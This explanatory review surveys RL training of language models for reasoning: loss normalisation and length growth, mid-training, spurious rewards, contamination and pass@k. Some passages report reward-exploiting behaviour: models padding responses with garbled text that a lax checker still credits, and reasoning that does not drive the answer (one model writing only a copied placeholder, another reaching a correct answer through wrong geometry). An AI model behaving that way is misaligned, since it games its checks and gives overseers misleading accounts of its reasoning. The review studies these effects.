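| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, per-response average | Weight per token, token-level sum | Total weight, token-level sum |
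|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | +1 | +0.002 | +1 | +500 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0002 | +1 | +5,000 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −0.002 | −1 | −500 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0002 | −1 | −5,000 |

The token-level sum is the textbook policy gradient. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the policy gradient multiplies the gradient of that whole sum by the advantage. Dividing by each response's length departs from this formula, but is meant to reduce noise. *VL Norm* (2025) shows that the variance of the undivided gradient grows in proportion to response length.

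Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, described the bias and proposed a corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant. They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Reward and response length rose together under both, but under GRPO the responses kept getting longer after the rise in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited that growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with similar accuracy. In a second experiment, on a Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training, score and length again rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length. Anyone who had seen only the GRPO run could have concluded that long reasoning was emerging in Llama.

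Some PPO implementations have the same bias as GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five public ones, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, and found that all five divided by response length even though PPO's formula doesn't.

Two other experiments link longer responses to wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong responses gave longer outputs than training on right ones alone. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school mathematics problems from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. The change is small and was measured on only 100 problems.

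### A disagreement about which loss causes growth

Tang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion when they compared the two losses on Ring's 104-billion-parameter model. The token-level sum made responses much longer, while the per-response average kept their length flat. They therefore switched from the sum to the average after Ring's first stage.

Papers disagree on whether the per-response average or the token-level loss makes responses longer. ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) attributes an "unhealthy" rise in length and entropy on Qwen2.5-32B to the per-response average, and adopts a token-level loss to fix it. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the token-level loss consistently gave longer responses than GRPO, and that these were not necessarily more accurate. Practitioners still confuse the two methods. *What Broke &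 Why*, a guide from November 2026, recommends the per-response average as a cure for length bias and credits Dr. GRPO with removing the bias of the token-level loss, when Dr. GRPO in fact removed the per-response average.

The arithmetic may reconcile the results. The four responses in the table could form a single group, since two right and two wrong answers give advantages of exactly +1 and −1. Neither loss would then favour a particular length overall, because the right and wrong answers at each length have equal and opposite weights. The per-response average still favours short right answers and long wrong ones, but the two effects cancel.

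The balance no longer holds when right and wrong answers differ in length. Suppose the right answers have 500 tokens and the wrong ones 5,000, as might happen with a weak model that rambles when it can't solve a problem. The per-response average penalises each token of the wrong answers only a tenth as strongly as it rewards each token of the right ones, so the rambling persists. The token-level loss applies the full penalty to every token. If the long answers are the right ones, the token-level loss rewards each of their tokens in full, and length grows quickly. A token-level loss therefore gives long responses more influence, whether they are right or wrong.

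This fits most of the evidence. *DAPO* reports that its longest samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, which a token-level loss suppresses. Liu, Chen and colleagues saw the growth mainly in wrong answers from a small model. Tang and colleagues used a much larger model and a format rule that denied credit to responses that never stopped, so more of their long responses were probably correct. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the opposite case, in which long wrong answers dominated a token-level loss and responses became shorter. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by varying the link between length and correctness while holding everything else fixed.

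Averaging over each response doesn't fully explain why length stayed flat in Tang and colleagues' comparison, because Open-Reasoner-Zero also averaged this way and its responses grew at all four model sizes. The KL penalty may be part of the explanation. Ring's first-stage objective sums the penalty over all tokens with a coefficient of 0.0001. If the researchers divided only the reward term by length, the penalty on a 2,000-token response would be as strong as with a coefficient of 0.2 in ordinary GRPO, five times DeepSeekMath's setting. A penalty that strong could hold length down by itself.

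Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that accuracy also affects length. When each response's loss is averaged over its tokens, they say, high accuracy shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly expects responses to grow on hard problems until the model solves most of them. But GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group, whether one response in eight is right or seven are, so accuracy alone shouldn't make responses longer or shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues accept that the effect is small in GRPO but expect it to matter more in GSPO, where clipping removes more of the negative samples and the positive ones dominate. In their experiments, multiplying each response's loss by its length, which restores equal weight per token, made responses grow faster and raised scores on the 2024 AIME by up to 6.9 points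 over GSPO.

The experiments also differ in ways that have little to do with the formula. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation as well as the division by length, so Liu, Chen and colleagues changed two things at once. When Nohara and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of rollouts, the responses of Qwen3-1.7B-Base got shorter and its test scores fell, but with one update per batch its responses grew steadily. Base models may be particularly sensitive to the per-response average, because the weights become more unequal as response lengths vary more. For a given problem, the standard deviation of response length was 1.1 times the mean in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, compared with 0.45 times in a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

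### Length inertia

Responses can also grow on problems that the model already solves. Tang and colleagues call this length inertia. They found that answers to simple questions the model got right on its first attempt kept getting longer as training went on. They suggest that the model learns to treat more tokens as a safer way to collect reward.

Responses also get longer on easy problems, which the reward on those problems doesn't fully explain. A correct answer earns the same reward at any length, and a group with only correct rollouts gives no learning signal. The growth probably spills over from harder problems, because the same weights produce both sets of answers.

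Tang and colleagues' measurement also has a weakness. A stronger model solves harder problems on its first attempt, so the set of "simple" questions may have become harder during training. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) avoids this by using one version of the model to choose a set of easy problems and keeping that set fixed. Accuracy on the set stayed largely stable while responses kept getting longer, whichever version the researchers used to choose the problems.

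The length limit also affects how long responses get. When Tang and colleagues raised it from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, average responses became nearly twice as long for only a marginal gain in reward. Responses grew on easier problems as well as difficult ones, although 67.6% of the problems in their data needed no more than 4,000 tokens. Much of the extra text was therefore wasted, and generating it takes a lot of compute.

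### Text after the answer

The endless garbled text that Ring produced under a loose format rule is the clearest case of length without benefit. The checker scored a response the same whether it stopped after its answer or carried on, so nothing discouraged the extra text. Text after a correct answer also receives the same positive advantage as the answer. If 3,000 tokens of nonsense follow a correct 300-token solution, a token-level loss gives the nonsense ten times as much total weight as the solution. This probably made the extra text more common until Tang and colleagues tightened the rule.

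### Rewards that shorten the reasoning at first

Length can also fall at the start of training if the reward favours short reasoning. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, replaced the checker with a score for how probable the model finds the reference answer after its own reasoning. For a problem $p$, reasoning $z$ and reference answer $a^*$, their main reward was

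$$R=\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,z).$$

The experiments used 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models that had already been trained to follow instructions, so this was not zero RL. When the reward was the logarithm of the answer's probability, the reasoning on mathematics with short answers shrank at first and then recovered. The Qwen model averaged 222 tokens of reasoning on the MATH set before training and 381 afterwards, compared with 452 after training with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The initial dip did not occur with right-or-wrong rewards or when the reward was the plain probability of the answer.

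The way the model produced its answer mainly affected the accuracy of the log-probability version, which scored 56.8% when it always took the most probable token and 44.2% when it sampled answers at random. The ordinary version scored 55.9% and 55.4%, respectively.

On long written answers such as proofs, the reasoning disappeared and did not return. The Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the model did about as well as one fine-tuned to write the answer without reasoning.

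Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the correct answer. The logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities, so a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to the log reward but less than 0.01 to the plain one. This would explain the early fall in length, though they say they have no complete explanation for the whole pattern. When they preserved the reasoning with a stronger KL penalty or a penalty on short responses, performance got worse.

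### Length penalties and forced stopping

Every training run has a maximum response length, and any response that reaches it is cut off. A cut-off response usually has no final answer and so counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. DAPO first left such responses out of the update, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. It later added a gradual penalty. With a maximum of 20,480 tokens, the penalty starts at 16,384 and rises linearly to 1 at the maximum. A correct response normally earns 1, so one with 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. The penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%, and switching to a token-level loss added one more point.

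A fixed threshold does not discourage padding on easy problems. The penalty that produced Nohara and colleagues' 24.7% result multiplies response length by the model's accuracy on that problem, so it penalizes extra tokens more where the model already succeeds. NVIDIA's ProRL, a much longer training run, used a cosine-shaped length penalty.

Choosing short examples is less dependable. Nohara and colleagues tried a published method that samples 16 responses per problem and trains on only the 8 shortest, but the responses still got longer. They suspect that the method discarded long failed responses, so training could no longer discourage them.

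### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Text that looks like careful reasoning may contribute little to the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that R1-Zero's responses to MATH problems were not necessarily more accurate when they included self-reflection. This comparison is inconclusive, since harder problems may prompt more reflection.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the connection more directly. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), comes from cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. If the reasoning has $T$ tokens and $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of them, then

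$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the final answer or anything else. If the probability of the final answer is 0.9 from the first token to the last, the reasoning has not changed it and CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first half and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

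The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether an outsider could follow the argument. The researchers deleted the final answer from the reasoning and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on each of 40 puzzle and algorithmic tasks, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, and SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing "reasoning process here" as its entire reasoning, copied from the placeholder in its instructions.

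A low CIR doesn't always mean that the reasoning was useless. If a model finds the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, with the probability going from 0.1 to 0.9, CIR is only about 0.04. A better test is to train the model to answer without reasoning and compare the accuracy. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to answer directly was more accurate by about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned did better by 18 points. The tasks differed in this way even though they all used the same kind of reward.

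Longer reasoning generally scored higher on both CIR and SR. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, length correlated with CIR at 0.7 and with SR at 0.59. But these were small, instruction-tuned models limited to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the 20,000-token responses of a model like Ring.

Yu and colleagues also found two ways to raise both measures. The first was to fine-tune the model before RL on explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, 64 examples were enough to bring CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65 by the end of RL. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to at least 50%. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which needs no examples from a stronger model. This improved both measures but left accuracy about the same.

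On the hardest MATH problems, rewarding answers alone raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. But neither CIR nor SR guarantees that the reasoning is correct. In the example that Yu and colleagues print, the trained model has to find the area of the region where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le-|x|+3$. It describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) and calculates an area of 4.5. The region is actually a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). Its area also happens to be 4.5, so a checker would mark the answer correct.

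## What the base model must already contain

The same RL training can affect base models very differently. Alibaba's Qwen models usually improve a great deal, while Meta's Llama models often stall or fall into repetition. Much of the difference comes from what each model writes before RL begins, because RL can only reinforce text that the model samples.

### The sampling constraint

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success about 1.6% of the time, since $1-0.999^{16}\approx0.016$. The other groups give no learning signal. If all 32 problems in each R1-Zero training step were this hard, a group with a success would appear about once every two steps. If the success rate were one in a million, the entire run would produce about five such groups. Real training sets also contain easier problems, and what the model learns from those can raise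 its success rate on the harder ones.

The same limit applies to habits such as checking a result. Suppose a model checks its work with probability $b$, and solves a problem with probability $s_1$ when it checks and $s_0$ when it doesn't. If a single logit $z$ controls $b$, the expected reward changes with $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[b\,s_1+(1-b)\,s_0\big]=b(1-b)(s_1-s_0).$$

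If checking adds 20 percentage points to the success rate, training's push towards checking is 0.05 for a model that checks half the time and 0.0002, or 250 times weaker, for one that checks once in 1,000 responses. No real model has a single switch for checking, but the formula shows that RL reinforces a habit only if the model already shows it sometimes and the habit helps.

### Qwen and Llama on the Countdown game

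*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error. The researchers trained both models with PPO for 250 steps, with four rollouts per puzzle.

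Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%. A lack of correct answers can't explain why Llama stalled there, since nearly a third of its attempts were earning the reward.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working from the target back to the given numbers). Verification and backtracking rose as Qwen improved, while Llama showed little of any of the four throughout. Later in training, Qwen largely stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Someone counting checking phrases would have taken this for a decline in checking.

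The Qwen base model already checked its work before any RL. It showed all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B and even Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times its size. The larger Llama generally showed them more often than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked. Zeng and colleagues also found these behaviours in larger Qwen base models, and Liu, Chen and colleagues found self-reflection in R1-Zero's base model. RL therefore probably produced the "aha moment" by making an existing behaviour more frequent. But these studies mostly establish that base models write reflective text, and provide less evidence about how often that text catches an error.

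It is unclear why Qwen has these habits, because its pre-training data is not public. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from two open collections of mathematical web pages and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even there.

### Priming Llama with the missing behaviours

To test whether the missing behaviours caused the gap, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 Countdown solutions before RL, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, following instructions to use certain behaviours and avoid others. After priming with backtracking, alone or combined with other behaviours, Llama improved substantially during RL. With the best combinations, it matched or exceeded the unprimed Qwen.

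Two control datasets tested whether longer responses alone would have been enough. One contained empty reasoning, and the other placeholder text as long as the real solutions. Llama still finished at only 30–35% after priming on either. Priming on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

Llama did as well after priming on solutions that used the desired behaviours but all ended in wrong answers as it did after priming on correct solutions. Priming evidently only had to make the behaviours common enough to reinforce, because the reward taught the model which answers were right during RL. The wrong solutions probably still contained plenty of valid arithmetic, so this result doesn't mean that any text with the right phrases would work.

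When the priming examples used all four behaviours, backtracking and verification increased during RL, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. The formula predicts this if the two that declined added little to the success rate. However, every priming dataset with real reasoning included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether any of the other behaviours would have been enough without it.

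Priming on Countdown solutions also teaches the model about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues tried a more general dataset of 8.3 million tokens, based on mathematical web pages that contained the behaviours. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote the pages as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama matched Qwen2.5-3B after further pre-training on this text and then RL, but improved little when the pre-training used similar pages without the behaviours. The rewriting instructions for the first dataset included an explicit request for the behaviours, so some may have come from Qwen2.5-32B rather than the original pages.

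A base model doesn't need to show these behaviours often. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-Small-24B almost never verified its answers at first, but it learned to do so without any priming. Matching the problems to each model's ability probably helped, since it gave weaker models more successes to learn from.

### Mid-training Llama

In mid-training, a broader remedy, developers continue next-token training on selected data before starting RL. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, used it to make Llama respond to RL more like Qwen. They first ran the same RL on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer. Llama began its responses with an answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, and its accuracy improved little or not at all.

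The choice of problems may have made Llama's difficulties worse. The RL problems came from levels 3 to 5 of the MATH set, and Llama solved only 7.4% of a 500-problem sample from all levels, even with four worked examples in its prompt.

The researchers then tested mid-training datasets, mostly with 20 billion tokens each. Quality mattered even among collections of mathematical web pages. Llama improved significantly during RL after training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, but after FineMath-4plus its responses again ran to the length limit. Replacing a tenth of the data with long worked solutions raised scores further, but also caused sudden collapses during RL. The most effective fix was to raise the length limit gradually, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 after 200 steps and to 8,192 after 320.

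Ordinary tests didn't fully predict how well a model would respond to RL. Checkpoints with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after it.

Wang and colleagues trained their final Llama models on 200 billion tokens, mainly from mathematical web pages. They then made three versions by training on another 20 billion tokens with long solutions, short solutions or a mixture. At 3 billion parameters, the long-solution version averaged 23.5% on the main tests before RL, the lowest of the three, but it did best after RL and matched Qwen2.5-3B.

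About 30% of the final 20 billion tokens for that version came from datasets of long reasoning, including solutions written by DeepSeek's models, so the result is partly distillation. Wang and colleagues list mid-training without such data as future work.

### PRISM

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested mid-training on seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They trained each one on about 27 billion tokens of web pages, conversations, and worked solutions in mathematics, code and science. Mathematics scores rose by 15 to 40 points before any RL.

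The table follows three of the models through both stages. The score gives equal weight to mathematics, code and graduate-level science.

| Base model | Before (%) | After mid-training (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |

Mid-training added more than RL in all three. Part of the mid-training gain may come from learning how to respond to the test prompts. Before mid-training, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 6.5% on MATH-500 in Runwal and colleagues' tests, but 20.8% when Wang and colleagues included four worked examples. The RL scores are also slightly inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

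When Runwal and colleagues skipped mid-training and ran RL directly on Llama, Mistral-7B and Granite, AIME scores stayed near zero. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H made moderate progress. They conclude that mid-training is essential for RL, but their choice of problems put the base models at a disadvantage. They selected mathematics problems that the mid-trained Granite solved exactly once in 16 attempts. The base models would have solved many of these far less often, so most of their groups of attempts probably contained no success. Easier problems might have narrowed the gap.

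The choice of RL problems is less likely to explain the effect of science data. When Runwal and colleagues added science data to Granite's mid-training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond after RL rose from 35.5% to 52.9%, even though the RL problems covered only mathematics and code. Adding science to the RL problems instead made almost no difference.

The weight changes also suggest that mid-training and RL affect the model differently. Mid-training changed about 91% of Granite's weights by more than 1%, while RL changed about 4% by that much. RL changed a similar share when it started from the original base model, but the results were much worse. The share of weights that RL changes is therefore a poor indicator of how much the model has learned from it.

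Mid-training can also weaken long-context retrieval. Training with an 8,000-token window reduced Granite's score on a test of retrieval in 128,000-token documents from 59.1% to 6.5%, and further work restored it only to 42.2%. The mid-training data for both Granite and OctoThinker included reasoning written by stronger models, so RL on these models is not strictly zero RL.

### When random rewards help

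Some gains from RL don't depend on a correct reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model with extra mathematical pre-training, using several kinds of reward and measured the change in its MATH-500 score.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Most common answer from the original model | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answer | 24.1 |
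| Random, with a 50% chance of 1 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo (open models from the Allen Institute for AI) mostly performed about the same or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

Random rewards shouldn't improve a model on average, because they are as likely to encourage a bad response as a good one. In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping, which can favour text the model already tends to write. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a clipping limit of 0.2. A token with an initial probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6 only updates that lower the probability take effect, and below 0.4 only updates that raise it do, so it stays near its starting point. A token at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability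 can't exceed 1, so clipping never blocks an increase, but it does block further decreases below 0.68.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency was to reason in Python code, which it could not run. It did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before RL and in over 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. The increase in code can't by itself account for the whole 21.4-point gain. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100% about 12.

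Prompting probably explains some of the rest. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

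These results cast the most doubt on methods said to need few or no correct answers. Shao and colleagues retested two of them, one that trains on a single problem and one that rewards answers that match the model's most common one. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on other models.

### Test problems in the training data

Qwen may also have memorized some of the answers. Wu and colleagues gave base models the first 60% of each test problem and had them continue the text. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest of the problem exactly.

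| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. It completed none of the problems from the two newer tests, so it had almost certainly seen many of the older ones in pre-training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, but no sign of memorisation in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2.

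To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They conclude that the earlier gains from spurious rewards came mainly from memorised answers, not from Qwen's mathematical ability.

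Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two. The new problems were long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Writing Python without running it is unlikely to help much with such calculations. Random rewards could therefore fail on these problems and still bring out useful habits on ordinary mathematics problems.

Contamination makes many earlier scores less reliable, some more than others. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO both reported their main results on the 2024 AIME with Qwen2.5-32B. Wu and colleagues didn't test that model, but they found that the 7-billion-parameter version could complete the text of four of the exam's 30 problems exactly. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the gains for Qwen call for similar caution, but those for Llama and Mistral are more reliable.

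Correct rewards still show a benefit on newer problems. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates the training data for all of Shao and colleagues' models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. During RL, two of Runwal and colleagues' mid-trained models also improved on the 2026 AIME, which was published after their training had ended. Memorised test problems also can't easily explain the gap between Qwen and Llama on Countdown, because Gandhi and colleagues generated the puzzles from random numbers.

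*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations for the gains from random rewards. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. It proposes instead that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. It also notes that the evidence of contamination in Qwen-Math comes from test sets such as MATH-500. This objection is weak because the disputed gain was measured on MATH-500.

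A review from October 2026, *Checking the Checkers*, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Random rewards on open models

OLMo is useful for studying this question because its developers released its training data and many intermediate checkpoints. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran RL on newly generated school-style arithmetic problems, starting from checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, to compare correct rewards with random ones.

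| Checkpoint | Average gain, correct rewards (points) | Average gain, random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens of pre-training | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3.9 trillion tokens, end of pre-training | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | – | 26.8 |

At the end of pre-training, the model got 2.5% of the problems right, but training with correct rewards raised its accuracy to between 61.5% and 90.5%. Random rewards began to work only in mid-training, when OLMo's developers switched to more selective and task-focused data. The problems were new, so memorised answers can't explain these gains. Mid-training may still have taught the model how to solve problems of this type.

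Random rewards had erratic effects. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. At the checkpoint with the largest average gain, four of eight runs rose from 13.5% to 59.0–77.5% and produced most of that gain. Mao and colleagues often emphasise the best run, but identifying that run requires knowing the correct answers. This instability may be why Shao and colleagues saw little benefit from random rewards on OLMo-2.

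Mao and colleagues also tested whether stronger models benefit because they write better rollouts. They trained the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the pre-training checkpoint, it gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5. When they came from the mid-training checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Better responses helped both checkpoints, but the mid-training checkpoint also gained more from the same responses.

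In another experiment, the researchers replaced each training question with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, a later mid-training checkpoint still raised its accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. In the successful runs, RL seems to have made the model better at using skills it already had, since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics.

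Occasional correct answers are not enough for RL to work well. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints both started at 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but with correct rewards the best run reached 8.5% from one and 55% from the other. If sampled answers were also correct 3.5% of the time, about 43% of 16-rollout groups would have contained a success to reinforce for either checkpoint.

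## Does RL add ability or select what is already there?

Zeng and colleagues raised the accuracy of all ten of their base models with RL. A model's accuracy can rise because it solves problems it couldn't solve before, or because it solves the same problems more reliably. To tell these apart, researchers try to measure the model's reasoning boundary, the set of problems it can solve within a large number of attempts. They usually estimate the size of this set with pass@k at a high $k$, such as 256 or 1,024.

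People arguing about whether RL adds ability or selects what is already there often conflate three claims. Sharpening means that RL raises the probability of solutions the base model already finds now and then, say from 20% to 80%. Extension means that RL raises the probability of solutions the base model would practically never write, say from one in a billion to one in ten. Invention means that RL produces methods found nowhere in the pre-training data.

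A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so in principle a base model can write any solution. Sharpening existing abilities and extending them therefore differ only in degree, and the line between them depends on how many attempts one counts. Pass@k can't show whether a model invented a solution, because researchers would need to know what the pre-training data contained.

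### The argument that RL only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case against extension, which earned a runner-up award for best paper at the NeurIPS conference. They compared pass@k curves for base models with curves for the same models after RL. Their argument has four steps:

1. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model solves more problems than the base model.
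2. As the number of attempts grows, the base model catches up and often overtakes it.
3. Pass@k at high $k$ shows which problems a model can solve at all.
4. The RL-trained model therefore can't solve more problems than its base model, and RL has added no ability.

Yue and colleagues limit the conclusion to current methods. They suggest that better exploration, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over several turns, might produce new reasoning.

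RL can make a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model might solve the easier one on 30% of attempts and the harder one on 2%. If RL changes those rates to 90% and 0.1%, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61% because the model now rarely solves the harder problem.

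### Whether the base model catches up

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) repeated the comparison with three random seeds, which few studies do. He trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and drew 256 samples for each test problem.

| | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@4 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
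| Base model | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| After GRPO | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |

The base model clearly catches up with the trained models, but it is less certain that it overtakes them, because the final gap is only 0.8 points and the three trained models' scores ranged from 67.6% to 68.9%.

Diversity collapse is a rise in pass@1 together with a fall in pass@k at high $k$. It can happen even when training rewards only correct answers. A method that a model uses in 20% of its attempts at a problem gets twenty times as many chances to be rewarded as one it uses in 1%. Reinforcing the common method takes probability away from the rare one, even if both are correct. This does no harm on that problem, but because the same weights handle other problems, the model may also become less likely to use the rare method where only that method works.

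Zhou traces the damage to problems that the base model solves on roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Often every attempt in a group fails on such a problem, so training on it directly helps little, while updates on easier problems make the model's output less varied. In a separate test on 3,000 problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 on these rarely solved problems by 39 points.

As a remedy, Zhou had the base model attempt each training problem 8 times. If it failed every time, he replaced the GRPO update for that problem with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Pass@1 then reached 29.0% and pass@256 reached 73.0%, both higher than with GRPO alone. He counts about 91 rarely solved problems lost with this method and 654 with GRPO alone. The second figure conflicts with his report of about 200 losses across all problems under GRPO, unless the two counts come from different problem sets.

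The model trained with the remedy also had a higher pass@256 than the base model, but that doesn't show that training added ability. Sharpening alone can raise pass@256. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 2%, pass@256 on that problem rises from 72% to 99%, even though the base model could already solve it.

### Lucky guesses and limited sampling

The third step in the argument treats any success within $k$ attempts as a sign of ability, but at high $k$ some successes are luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 256 attempts 23% of the time and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Language models don't guess evenly, but they can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. A base model whose answers vary more than the RL-trained model's will get more of these lucky successes, which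 could explain part of its advantage at high $k$.

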